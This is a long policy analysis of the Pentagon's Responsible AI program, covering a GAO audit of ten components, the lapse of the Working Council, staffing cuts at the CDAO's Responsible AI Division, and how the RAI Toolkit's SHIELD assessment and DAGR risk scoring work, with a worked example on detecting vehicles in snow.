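GAO's survey comes closer to showing what happened in practice. It was part of an audit, conducted from September 2024 to October 2026, after a Senate committee asked for a review of how the department was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, GAO surveyed ten components: the five military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force), Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Each answered for one AI use case, a specific situation in which it uses AI. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

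The components made more progress in organizing oversight than in work on the AI systems themselves. EconoTimes reports that all ten had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to their case. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. But six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and the other three did not know. Four said no requirements for their case matched the Responsible AI tenets.

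The finding about requirements is probably the most serious, because formal requirements determine what a contractor has to deliver and what a tester has to check. Hicks made "requirements validation" one of the six tenets for this reason. If the requirements don't reflect the tenets, whether a project follows them depends on the good will of its team. The finding doesn't prove that the four projects were unsafe, since some may have had safety requirements under other names or begun before the Pathway existed.

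"Don't know" is also a weaker answer than "no", and an early-stage project might not have decided how it will handle monitoring. But the reliable principle, which had been policy for five years by 2025, requires testing throughout a system's life, so whoever answers for a project should be able to say whether it has a plan for that testing.

Two components described obstacles that more meetings would not remove. The Marine Corps response said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny. The Air Force's said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. These problems have little to do with who is president, and they are likely to matter more as the department puts more commercial models on its classified networks.

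As GAO noted, none of these proportions applies to the Pentagon as a whole. The ten cases are less than 3% of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, a result of four out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true share. CDAO officials said that the real total was probably higher than 378 and that they were still collecting information, nearly four years after the Pathway called for an inventory of every AI activity.

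The survey is also limited because the components answered it by August 2025, five months before Hegseth's AI strategy, though the auditors kept their summaries of the ten cases current through March 2026. The answers are a reasonable baseline for judging the strategy's effects if someone asks the same components the same questions again.

### The lapse of the Working Council

The Working Council's break, from late 2024 until August 2025, covered almost all of the survey period. CDAO officials attributed it to work on a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, EconoTimes reports. Both are closely related to the Council's own purpose. If the explanation is honest, it suggests a small, overworked staff rather than hostility toward Responsible AI.

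Officials from four components said that during the lapse they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration", in the words of the audit as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. Air Force officials, who were building their own governance system, found it hard to learn what other components were doing.

The department had missed an early chance to prevent this. The Pathway told the Council's members to "formalize its role through a charter", with the CDAO's approval. In October 2026 the Council still had no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet, and the auditors warned that the Council could lapse again. A charter would not have given the staff more time, but if it had required quarterly meetings, for example, someone would have had to explain the missed meetings to the governing council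 by early 2025.

The Council stopped meeting under Biden and started again under Trump, which suggests that the new administration did not cause the whole decline. Meetings resumed in the month when the department placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, almost a year after GAO's auditors began work. Either the new management or the auditors' questions may have prompted the restart.

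### Problems older than the change of administration

The best evidence of earlier weakness is the DoD Inspector General's evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's (CDAO) governance of AI. It was published on November 14, 2024, and covers work that ended that June. The evaluators had also intended to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI, but they found enough wrong with its strategy and policy work to concentrate on that alone. They did not assess the Pathway's lines of effort, so their findings concern the office that was supposed to lead the plan, not the plan itself.

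Hicks had ordered a charter for the CDAO by June 1, 2022. Two years after that deadline, the charter and the instruction that would put it into effect were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of policy staff in the administrative office that shared the job. The CDAO and the chief information officer disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and therefore about which of them was responsible for it. The evaluators also found that more than 60 official documents still listed one of the four organizations merged into the CDAO in 2022 as their owner. The draft charter and instruction dealt with only six of these documents.

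John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy, neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. He objected to the criticism that the office lacked an approved plan for carrying out the 2023 AI strategy, saying staff were already following written guidance. But he agreed it was "credible" that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI, and suggested blaming its "siloed structure".

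Hicks signed the CDAO's charter nearly two and a half years late, four days after the evaluation came out. Federal News Network later reported that the instruction was still a draft and that Washington Headquarters Services, an administrative agency, was reviewing it, which can take months.

GAO had been reporting similar problems for years. In March 2022, before the Pathway appeared, it warned that the components' roles in AI were not clearly defined. In December 2023 it recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed. In August 2024 it promised to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, but said it would need more money to carry out the recommendation fully. As of September 2025, the Pentagon had given GAO no further information.

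The table sorts the main problems by what is known from before and after the handover.

| Problem | Before January 20, 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No charter for the Working Council | The Pathway called for one in June 2022 | Still missing in October 2026 |
| Council not meeting | Meetings stopped in late 2024 | No meetings until August 2025 |
| No metrics for Responsible AI | The Pathway called for them in June 2022 | Still missing at the time of the audit |
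| Unfinished lines of effort | No known count | 29 of 64 in April 2026 |
| Unclear roles | Warnings in March 2022 and November 2024 | CDAO charter in force, but the office moved in August 2025 |
| Gaps in individual projects | No comparable survey | Found in mid-2025 |

The missing charter, the missing metrics and the confusion over roles all date from the Biden years. The Council also stopped meeting in those years, though the new leaders could have called a meeting well before August 2025. The gaps in individual projects are harder to date, but many probably predate the inauguration. The survey took place only five to seven months after it, and military programs usually write their requirements well before they field anything.

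During the Biden years the office was behind schedule but was still gaining authority and producing new tools. The strongest evidence of later damage is that by early 2026 CDAO officials considered it unlikely that they would fill the vacant Responsible AI positions while the office was being reorganized. The plan might have run late under any president, but the main change after the handover was that the office became less likely to catch up.

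### What the Pentagon has agreed to do

GAO's two recommendations were a charter for the Working Council and action on the Responsible AI Division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email. EconoTimes reported in late October 2026 that GAO listed both as open and had set no completion date.

The department's agreement with a recommendation does not ensure that it will act. Earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry them out. The department has acted on some advice, but slowly. In March 2024, two years after the 2022 audit, the CDAO issued guidance that included a yearly review of whether the AI strategy needed updating, and GAO accepted this as meeting one of its recommendations.

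The charter is the easier of the two new promises to keep and check. It would be a short document, it needs no new money, and the CDAO can approve it under the Pathway. Filling the vacancies requires money and permission to hire, so if the Council still has no charter in October 2027, a year after the audit, there will be little reason to expect progress on them.

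## What happened to the Responsible AI offices, their staff and their authority

GAO wants the Pentagon to fill vacancies in the Responsible AI Division, the team inside the CDAO that runs the program. The division survived the change of administration, apparently with the same chief, and lost little formal authority, mainly because it had never had much. But by February 2026, three of its ten authorized positions were filled, and it was one level further from the deputy secretary than a year earlier.

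### A team of advisers

The Pentagon's first AI ethics staff worked at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where Alka Patel led them from 2020. After the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the Center in 2022, Diane Staheli led the new Responsible AI Division. Matthew Kuan Johnson followed her. An undated Potomac Officers Club speaker biography, *Acting Chief of Responsible AI (RAI)*, lists him as acting chief, and he was chief by July 2025.

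According to his official biography from that month, CDAO's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson* (2025), the division built tools, assessments, training and governance processes for applying the AI Ethical Principles and was the department's "primary technical advisor" on Responsible AI. It had also just issued the department's guidance on developing and using generative AI.

This description gives the division no power to approve, delay or stop a project. Its staff could draft a requirement, but only someone more senior could make it binding. If the staff found that a program for flagging suspicious ships in satellite images had never been tested on images taken through cloud, they could tell the program's manager, suggest a test and lend a tool for running it. If the manager went ahead without the test, officials in the manager's own component would decide whether to accept the risk. The division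 could only take its objection to the Working Council or to the CDAO's leaders. A team like this depends heavily on having a council that meets and a boss with access to the department's top leaders.

The CDAO's organization chart of February 13, 2025, about three weeks after the inauguration, still has a box for Responsible AI (CDAO, 2025). The box appears to be under the deputy for policy, along with strategy and international engagement. A different deputy ran both acquisition and assurance, so the people who explained the principles and the people who tested AI systems seem to have had different bosses even before the reorganization. The chart is good evidence that the office still existed, but it doesn't show how many people worked there.

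### Three people in ten positions

Bot Mutiny, citing GAO's audit, reports that the ten positions come from a 2023 resourcing memo, including one for an AI ethicist. The memo also called for expertise in systems engineering and program management. Bureaucracy Times points out that GAO did not say which seven positions were vacant, so outsiders can't tell whether the division still had an ethicist in February 2026.

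The division had 30% of the staff that the department's leaders thought it needed in 2023. This does not necessarily mean that seven people left, because there is no known public count for January 2025 and the CDAO may never have filled some of the positions it was authorized to fill. The figure also probably leaves out contractors.

The department's need for such staff has grown since then. If three people divided up the 378 reported AI use cases and did nothing else for 250 working days a year, each case would get about two days of one person's time. With ten people, it would get between six and seven. The division was never supposed to examine every project, but this workload helps explain why it relied on a self-assessment that project teams could complete on their own.

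CDAO officials expected the vacancies to last through the restructuring. That is more worrying than the head count, because a small office that is hiring can recover within a year or two.

GAO had described a broader version of the problem in December 2023, when it found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills. The audit called on the department to set a timeline, assign responsibility for identifying these workers and positions, and bring its main personnel plan into line with its strategy. The department has partly revised the plan. The version for 2024 and 2025 included pilot programs for hiring AI specialists, but it still used loose terms such as "digital talent" that also cover other workers. The department expected to finish assigning responsibility by March 2027. It can't determine how many AI specialists it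 lost in 2025 until it can count them.

### The wider losses of 2025

The division's vacancies were part of a much larger reduction. In February 2025 Hegseth announced plans to cut the department's civilian workforce by 5% to 8%. The department froze most hiring and offered a deferred resignation program, which paid employees for some months if they agreed to leave. By the end of the year it had eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions, about 10% of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

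GAO found that the department had not evaluated the cuts' effects. Defense One (2026) reports that it also had no plans to assess how they affected productivity, and that at least three organizations had failed to give Congress a required explanation of cuts in the 2026 budget request. Two of them, the Joint Staff and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have roles in Responsible AI. The department was not collecting the information that would show whether the cuts damaged that work.

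The CDAO lost many of its leaders during the same months. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*, those who had left by the spring of 2025 included the officials in charge of mission analytics and command-and-control work, the director of the Defense Digital Service and her team, and Bonnie Evangelista, the acting deputy for acquisition and assurance. One official told the outlet that the organization was "clearly in crisis". A defense official answered that many of the personnel changes were improvements that matched people to the office's functions.

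The top job also changed hands repeatedly. Radha Plumb, the last CDAO of the Biden years, left in January 2025, and Douglas Matty took over that spring. Matty left in December to work on the Golden Dome missile defense project (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*, 2025). Andrew Mapes then ran the office until Cameron Stanley became its permanent head in 2026. The CDAO also appears to have closed its chief technology officer's directorate, since that position is on the February 2025 chart but not on the CDAO's 2026 leadership page.

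Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* gave a much larger figure in 2025, reporting that the CDAO had lost two top architects and supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". The sentence is in a passage about upgrading Advana, a data platform that the CDAO ran, so "its" probably refers to the upgrade team rather than the whole office. The article later discusses why losing "a few staffers" had such a big effect, and that would be an odd way to describe losing more than half the CDAO. An anonymous official quoted in the article also put turnover at "close to what, 60 percent", which sounds like a guess. Neither statement is about the Responsible AI Division, and the Pentagon called the claims of dysfunction unfounded. The figure is decent evidence only of trouble at Advana.

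The CDAO continued to recruit. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who took charge of the office in August 2025, said he had to "rebuild talent" there and was on a "recruiting binge". An article on a George Washington University site describes "recruiting Tuesdays", when he and his team called, emailed and interviewed candidates. If Michael could hire for the CDAO while most of the Responsible AI positions stayed empty, the vacancies probably reflect his priorities at least as much as a general shortage of money or permission to hire.

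### The move to Research and Engineering

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the CDAO's move in a memo dated August 14, 2025, effective immediately. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary since Hicks created it, and Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" CDAO. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the change "an effective demotion".

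Feinberg argued that the move would put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official and bring research closer to use in the field. He said it would also make clear who would look after and pay for the department's large AI platforms, and simplify oversight without affecting the office's legal duties. The CDAO's announcement (2025) linked the move to the goal of becoming an "AI-first enterprise". A defense official told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that the move would not add layers of review. Nine months later Mapes, by then the office's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office "move much more quickly".

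Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the military would take the move to mean that AI "isn't a priority". A week after Feinberg's memo, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) set out the objection more fully in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. They feared that people in the department would again treat AI tools as research projects, even when the tools were ready for wide use. The CDAO's policies and products would also have to pass through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which had slowed adoption before. As an example of what the old arrangement could do, they cited a CDAO-led program to modernize command centers, which produced a basic working version in eighteen months and went into use around the world six months after that. Plumb had run the CDAO until January,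 so she was partly defending her own record.

The dispute was mostly about speed, and both sides wanted faster adoption. Plumb and Horowitz rejected the idea that adopting AI quickly conflicts with using it responsibly. Five months before Hegseth issued his AI strategy, they wrote that the Trump administration had embraced the Pentagon's guardrails. Their prediction of slower adoption has not held up well so far. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. He also said that the CDAO's tools had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

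The Responsible AI division could only advise, and the move took away some of its best access to the people it needed to persuade. Neither side discussed this drawback. The CDAO could once take a dispute with a service, or with the research and engineering office itself, directly to the deputy secretary. It now has to go through Michael, whose job includes accelerating the same projects and whose office runs the board that can waive testing rules. Closer ties to researchers may produce better methods for testing AI, but there is no public sign of that yet.

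Congress could order a different arrangement. The Congressional Research Service points to the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military and also once reported to the research and engineering office. Senior officials reportedly said this arrangement had "impeded its influence", and Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

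### "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First"

A month after the move, the division had a new motto. Johnson's *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, a set of slides from September 2025, presents its work under the words "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First", with a line of work for each phrase:

- "Build Trust" covered the RAI Toolkit, a portal for sharing assurance tools and documents, technical help for projects, and the red teaming of frontier AI, in which testers attack the most advanced models to find out how they fail.
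- "Drive Adoption" covered policies on assurance, advice on buying AI, and efforts to find and reduce "policy barriers".
- "Field First" meant working with allies, companies and other agencies, and included chairing a White House working group on AI assurance.

Partnerships with allies have little to do with fielding anything first, so the division seems to have attached a slogan that would please its new leaders to work it was already doing. Johnson also quoted Hicks, eight months after she had left office, about winning "not in spite of our values, but because of them". He explained Responsible AI as ensuring that systems do what they should, don't do what they shouldn't, and have the trust of the people who use them in war. The first two parts are close to the "reliable" and "governable" principles.

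In the slides, Johnson also listed three constraints on the division's work: AI was advancing quickly, too few people were trained in assurance, and methods for aligning and testing AI were still immature. He proposed to crowdsource the work, automate it and draw on several disciplines. Crowdsourcing and automation are sensible ways for a very small team to cope, but someone still has to judge whether the results are good enough.

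A later biography, the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, is undated but uses the name "Department of War", so it dates from September 2025 or later. The table compares it with the July biography and the slides.

| Work described | July 2025 biography | September 2025 slides | Later biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the AI Ethical Principles | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
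| Training and culture | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| RAI Toolkit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red teaming of frontier AI | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing policy barriers | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Work with allies | On a NATO review board | Yes | Not mentioned |
| White House council of AI officers | Co-chairs risk management group | Chairs assurance group | Chairs assurance group |

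The later biography is shorter, so a single omission means little, but most of the changes shift the emphasis away from ethics and toward testing. "AI red teaming" also replaced "algorithmic bias" in Johnson's listed specialties, although "AI ethics" stayed on the list.

This seems to be an adaptation that has kept useful testing work going. Defenders of Responsible AI had always said it would speed up adoption, and red teaming frontier models is closer to what most AI safety researchers do than anything described in the July biography. For the work on bias and on teaching the wider department to apply the principles, it looks more like a change of purpose. Those subjects had the least support from the new leadership, and a division with seven vacancies had to drop some of its work.

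CDAO officials told GAO that the division was responsible for accelerating adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and also for "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". Those barriers could be rules that hinder testing or rules that require it. Any tester would want to remove a rule that keeps assurance tools off classified networks, but a requirement for three months of testing may be a barrier only to a manager who wants to field a system quickly. A list of the barriers the division has removed could show which kind they were. It would be even more useful to know when the division last advised against fielding a system, and whether that advice was followed.

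### Who does the work now

GAO found that three offices inside the CDAO have significant roles in Responsible AI. The division provides technical expertise, the Policy Branch writes and revises the rules, and the Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from the use of Responsible AI tools and share them across the department. Some of the division's work may already have moved to other offices. According to a summary of budget documents by HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, the program aimed in fiscal years 2025 and 2026 to transfer key capabilities to other CDAO directorates and to partners elsewhere in the Pentagon. If those transfers happened, more than three people now work on Responsible AI, though some of them answer to managers with other goals.

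The CDAO's former director of assurance and assessment, for example, now leads the department's adoption of frontier AI and launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, according to his CDAO biography. His assurance experience is probably good for safety, but his job is to get new models to users quickly, and he can't also serve as an independent check on that work.

The CDAO's leaders say little about this work in public. In his May 2026 testimony, Stanley did not mention the division, the principles or AI assurance, and the closest he came was calling the department's AI agents "responsible tools". The CDAO's website groups its work under speed, focus and trust, and under trust it promises to make systems "secure and responsible". The 2026 leadership page lists only senior leaders and program directors. The chief of Responsible AI is not on it, but the chief appears to have ranked below those officials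 in early 2025 as well, so the absence does not show that the position is gone. Kaleb Redden, the deputy for policy, is on the page and is probably the most senior official with direct responsibility for this work.

In the services and agencies, the work falls to the Responsible AI leads and to whatever oversight bodies each component has set up. The components are closer to the projects than the CDAO is, and they have money for them and authority over them, so a lead in the Air Force may be able to change a system that Johnson's team could only comment on. But each component has to find its own staff for this work during department-wide cuts. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that those cuts also took more than half of the Pentagon's operational test office. There is no known public list of the leads, so an outside group would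 have to ask each component whether its lead is still there and has time for the job.

The central team also depends heavily on Johnson, who is the division's chief, the main designer of its toolkit, and the chair of the White House working group. If he left while the CDAO was not filling Responsible AI vacancies, the division could shrink to two people, and outside partners might lose the person they had mostly worked with.

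## How the Responsible AI Toolkit works, and whether it is still maintained and used

The Responsible AI Division leaves project teams to assess themselves with the RAI Toolkit, the part of the Pentagon's program that outsiders can most easily read and copy. The CDAO was still advertising it in August 2026, by then under its third name. But there is no public record of a Pentagon project completing it, and in January 2026 part of the site still described Biden-era priorities.

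### Origins and legal standing

The CDAO opened the toolkit to the public on November 14, 2023. Its announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), described the toolkit as a "voluntary process" for aligning AI projects with the AI Ethical Principles.

Much of the toolkit's content came from outside the CDAO. The office started from the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, according to the Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*. According to the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, staff also drew on the AI risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in early 2023 and on IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for dealing with ethical concerns during design.

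To turn the principles into tasks, the staff went through them phrase by phrase and worked out which activity or tool each phrase required. They also surveyed the tools already on the market and matched them to the phrases to see what they still had to build. For example, the governable principle requires a system to be able to detect unintended consequences. For a program that detects objects in images, the staff matched this requirement to tools that estimate when an image is too unfamiliar for the program to judge.

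CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* acknowledges that the toolkit "does not, in itself, possess any legal or policy authority", so a team that ignores it breaks no rule. CDAO argues that the answers save work later, because a team can reuse them when it applies for an authority to operate, the permission a system needs to run on Pentagon networks, or when an autonomous weapon goes through review under Directive 3000.09.

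### The SHIELD assessment

The main part of the toolkit is a long questionnaire called the SHIELD assessment. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* divides it into seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, deployment and use. SHIELD itself stands for six kinds of activity, which match the stages only roughly:

- Set Foundations: identify the laws, policies and ethical questions that apply, and list what could go wrong.
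- Hone Operationalizations: turn those concerns into things the team can measure.
- Improve & Innovate: reduce the risks and look for better designs.
- Evaluate Status: test whether the fixes worked.
- Log for Traceability: check that the documentation is complete, and share the lessons.
- Detect via Continuous Monitoring: watch for declining performance once the system is in use.

Notes called Statements of Concern connect the six. Each describes a risk or an opportunity in a sentence or two, with its likelihood and impact, and the team updates it throughout the project. Labels on the questions show who should do the work, who is accountable for it, and who only needs to know.

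The CDAO marks some questions as "gates" that a team should settle before moving to the next stage. But it lets the team decide what counts as settled, on the reasonable ground that the team knows its own field. The office planned to add benchmarks for common military uses, which would have made lenient thresholds easier to spot.

The toolkit also lists about 70 tools for jobs such as finding bias in data or explaining a model's output. Most are open-source software from outside the Pentagon. The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* states that the office does not endorse any of them, and staff need the usual approval before installing one.

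At the end, a team can export its answers as a PDF or as JSON, a format other software can read. A good record contains the Statements of Concern, a description of the data, the test results and the names of the people responsible. The last stage also includes instructions for teams to add what they learned to a repository of use cases and to report near misses to a separate incident repository.

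### Scoring risks with DAGR

The toolkit comes with the CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* for rating risks. A team sorts its risks into six categories (social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability) and deals with problems in the data first, because fixes elsewhere depend on that. It then rates each risk's probability and consequence on four-level scales and combines the two into a score.

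A likely event with extreme consequences scores 12. If a safeguard makes the same event very unlikely, the score falls to 4. When one AI system depends on another, part of the other system's risk carries over. In the CDAO's example, a 30% dependency on a system that scores 7 adds 2.1 points.

The responsible decision maker sets the acceptable limits. In the CDAO's example, every risk must score below 6 and every category must total below 30, with no risk of harm to people or the environment. A project that exceeds its limits should go to a higher official, but the CDAO does not intend DAGR as a pass-or-fail test.

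That is fortunate, because the arithmetic is crude. "Very unlikely" covers any probability up to about 20%, so a disaster with a one-in-five chance gets the same score as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Adding up the scores also penalizes thorough teams. Under the illustrative limits, a team that finds eight technological risks scoring 4 each has a total of 32, which is too high, but it would have had an acceptable 28 if it had overlooked one of them. DAGR is more useful for getting people to list and discuss risks than for its totals.

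### A worked example

Suppose a team is building a program that flags military vehicles in drone images, so that an analyst knows where to look first. The program has to flag at least 90% of the vehicles. The numbers in this example are invented.

**Set Foundations.** While listing risks, someone notices that nearly all the training images were taken in summer. The team writes a Statement of Concern that the program may miss vehicles in snow. The team rates this as likely, with extreme consequences because a convoy could drive into an ambush, which gives a DAGR score of 12.

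**Hone Operationalizations.** The team now decides what to measure. The CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* has questions on whether the data underrepresents some classes, which type of error is worse, and how error rates differ between groups, so the team sorts its test images by ground condition. The program catches 920 of 1,000 vehicles overall, which meets the requirement, but only 50 of the 100 in snow. The team finds this problem because it used the toolkit. If it had checked only the requirement, it would have had no reason to sort the images.

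**Improve & Innovate.** The team retrains the program with winter images and installs a tool that warns the analyst when an image looks very different from the training data.

**Evaluate Status.** The second test gives these results:

| Ground | Vehicles in test | Caught at first | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 900 | 870 (97%) | 870 (97%) |
| Snow | 100 | 50 (50%) | 70 (70%) |
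| All | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 940 (94%) |

The program still misses three in ten vehicles in snow. The team could keep working on it or restrict it to places without snow, which would fit the reliable principle that AI should have well-defined uses. But this is also when the team could most easily ignore the problem. It could decide that the 90% requirement applies only to the overall figure, or argue that the new warning makes a missed vehicle "very unlikely", which would cut the DAGR score from 12 to 4 without further evidence. Nobody outside the team has to agree, and the gate is only a recommendation.

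**Log for Traceability.** If the team records the 70%, the official deciding whether to authorize the program and an investigator after an ambush can both find it. A file with only the 94% will look complete but mislead them both. Anyone reading a finished assessment should first check whether it breaks down the results by operating conditions.

**Detect via Continuous Monitoring.** In winter, the share of vehicles that are in snow rises from 10% to 60%, and the unchanged program now detects only about 81% of all vehicles. The last stage of the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* covers this sort of change in conditions and calls for a procedure to switch off or roll back a misbehaving system. The team may still not notice the decline, because an analyst who looks only at flagged images never sees the misses. Someone has to check a sample of the unflagged images, which takes up some of the time the program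 was supposed to save.

### The generative AI version

*DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, February 2024) listed a planned version for generative AI. The CDAO released this version on December 11, 2024, with questions and tools for the particular risks of generative AI. According to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the aim was to put the department's guidance on generative AI into practice. There is no known later version.

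The release date weakens the CDAO's claim that work on a generative AI toolkit was one reason the Working Council did not meet until August 2025. The first version was out by mid-December, so that work can explain only the start of the period without meetings, unless staff spent the following months revising the toolkit.

### Three names for one toolkit

By September 2025 the CDAO had renamed the toolkit the "Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit" on its own home page, keeping the abbreviation. The office also changed "responsible AI practice" to "reliable AI practice" in the description but left the reference to the AI Ethical Principles unchanged.

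This was at least four months before Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI", so it cannot have been a response to his strategy. The staff may have wanted to protect the toolkit by dropping a word that the new leadership might dislike. If so, they did it inconsistently, as dated copies of official pages show:

| Official page | Date of copy | Name of the toolkit or guide |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit home page | September 2025 | Reliable |
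| DAGR guide | January 2026 | Responsible |
| Marketplace listing | February 2026 | Responsible |
| List of resources | June 2026 | Responsible |
| Download page for the generative AI version | July 2026 | Responsible |
| Marketplace listing | August 2026 | AI Assurance |

The CDAO buys AI from companies through a marketplace called Tradewinds. In February 2026, the CDAO's listing there included a promise of alignment with the "DoW AI Ethical Principles" and "responsible AI best practices". By August, the CDAO had changed the second phrase to "AI assurance best practices" and removed "ethical considerations" from its description of what the toolkit helps teams address. It had kept the reference to the Ethical Principles, which is decent evidence that it still regarded them as current seven months after Hegseth's strategy.

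The other old names probably survived through neglect. The CDAO's *Resources* page, for example, still marked documents from 2023 as "New" in June 2026.

### Changes to the questions

Edits to the questions matter more than the name. An early version of the ideation stage, the CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation*, told teams to consider civil rights and bias among their risks and suggested a procedure for weighing ethical tradeoffs. It also asked how they would measure a reduction in "moral injuries", the lasting distress people can suffer after taking part in something they believe is wrong. The same stage in what appears to be a later version of the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* omits all of this and refers teams to a Joint Chiefs of Staff risk manual instead of DAGR.

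The later version kept the question about whether error rates are consistent for "edge cases and imbalanced groups", which would catch the snow problem. It also added questions about data privacy and clarified that a project should oversee all its vendors, including those that do not supply algorithms. The cuts matter little for testing a system, but they matter more to a team whose system works as intended and might still be wrong to use.

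Neither version has a date, so it is unclear whether the change of administration led to the cuts. The later version still has "Responsible AI Toolkit" in its header, so the CDAO probably made the edits before it changed the name, possibly while Biden was president. It may have made some of them just to shorten a long form.

In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna presented division slides showing a "GATE" filter that displayed only the most essential questions. By September 2025, Johnson's slides gave the same description to a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" and no longer mentioned sorting questions by ethical principle. A short set of questions helps a small team, but the new label could encourage a hurried manager to treat it as the whole assessment.

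### Whether anyone maintains the site

The CDAO was probably still developing the software in 2025. That September, its home page offered user accounts and shared workspaces, which do not appear in the division's 2024 slides.

The written guidance had received less attention. The latest known copy of any page on the toolkit's site is a January 2026 copy of the DAGR guide, which still referred to the department "elevating climate change as a national security priority", a year into an administration with very different views. The CDAO had also promised to expand DAGR into a full risk management framework with NIST, with a first version due in the third quarter of 2024, but there is no public sign that it did. It is not known when the SHIELD questions were last changed.

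Official pages gave mixed evidence in 2026 about whether the toolkit was still maintained and used. In July, the CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still had teams ask themselves whether they were "effectively leveraging" the toolkit. But the CDAO's *AI Assurance* page had only "Coming Soon" under its heading in both May and August.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and on November 13 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office has consolidated its public resources on a new website and that existing programs will continue. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that the new site names only two of the office's leaders and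 that Pentagon spokespeople would not provide an updated organizational chart.

Neither report mentions the toolkit, and there is no public confirmation that its site survived the move. The toolkit had a separate web address, so a redesign of the main site would not necessarily have removed it. The toolkit may need a fourth name under Trump's order. A working site would show only that the office is paying for hosting. A dated revision of the questions or a prompt reply from the team's contact address would be better evidence of maintenance.

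### The evidence of use

The CDAO has published no count of accounts, saved projects or completed assessments. No contract or military service is publicly known to require the toolkit. The division hoped the toolkit would allow "empirical tracking" of how Responsible AI affects the success of missions, but has released no such results.

The public evidence is about training, interest abroad and marketing:

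- Robinson and Hanna (2023) included the toolkit in a Carnegie Mellon University exercise, in which players had to consult one part of SHIELD while planning a project.
- The division worked with NATO on a version for the alliance, according to Brooks, in *The DoD’s Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*. In 2024 it was also discussing the toolkit with US intelligence agencies, and Johnson and Hanna named South Korea as another possible partner.
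- Pryon, an AI company that markets to the government, says it follows every step of SHIELD. This is the company's own claim.
- In FedTech's *Building Responsible AI for Agencies* (2025), an executive at the data storage company NetApp said that developers use the toolkit to look for bias in data sets. The executive named no project or agency.

None of this shows that the toolkit changed a military system, but teams may be using it without leaving a public record. They seldom publish internal risk assessments, and some may have copied the questions into their own documents without opening an account.

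The CDAO could settle much of this quickly, because it should be able to count accounts and workspaces. It also gathers statistics on site visits, although it regularly destroys the raw logs, according to its *Privacy and Security* page. A congressional office or GAO could ask how many projects have answered all the gate questions, and then ask to see five of those assessments. The assessments would be more useful than the count, because they would show whether the teams had changed anything in response to the questions.

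### Classified networks

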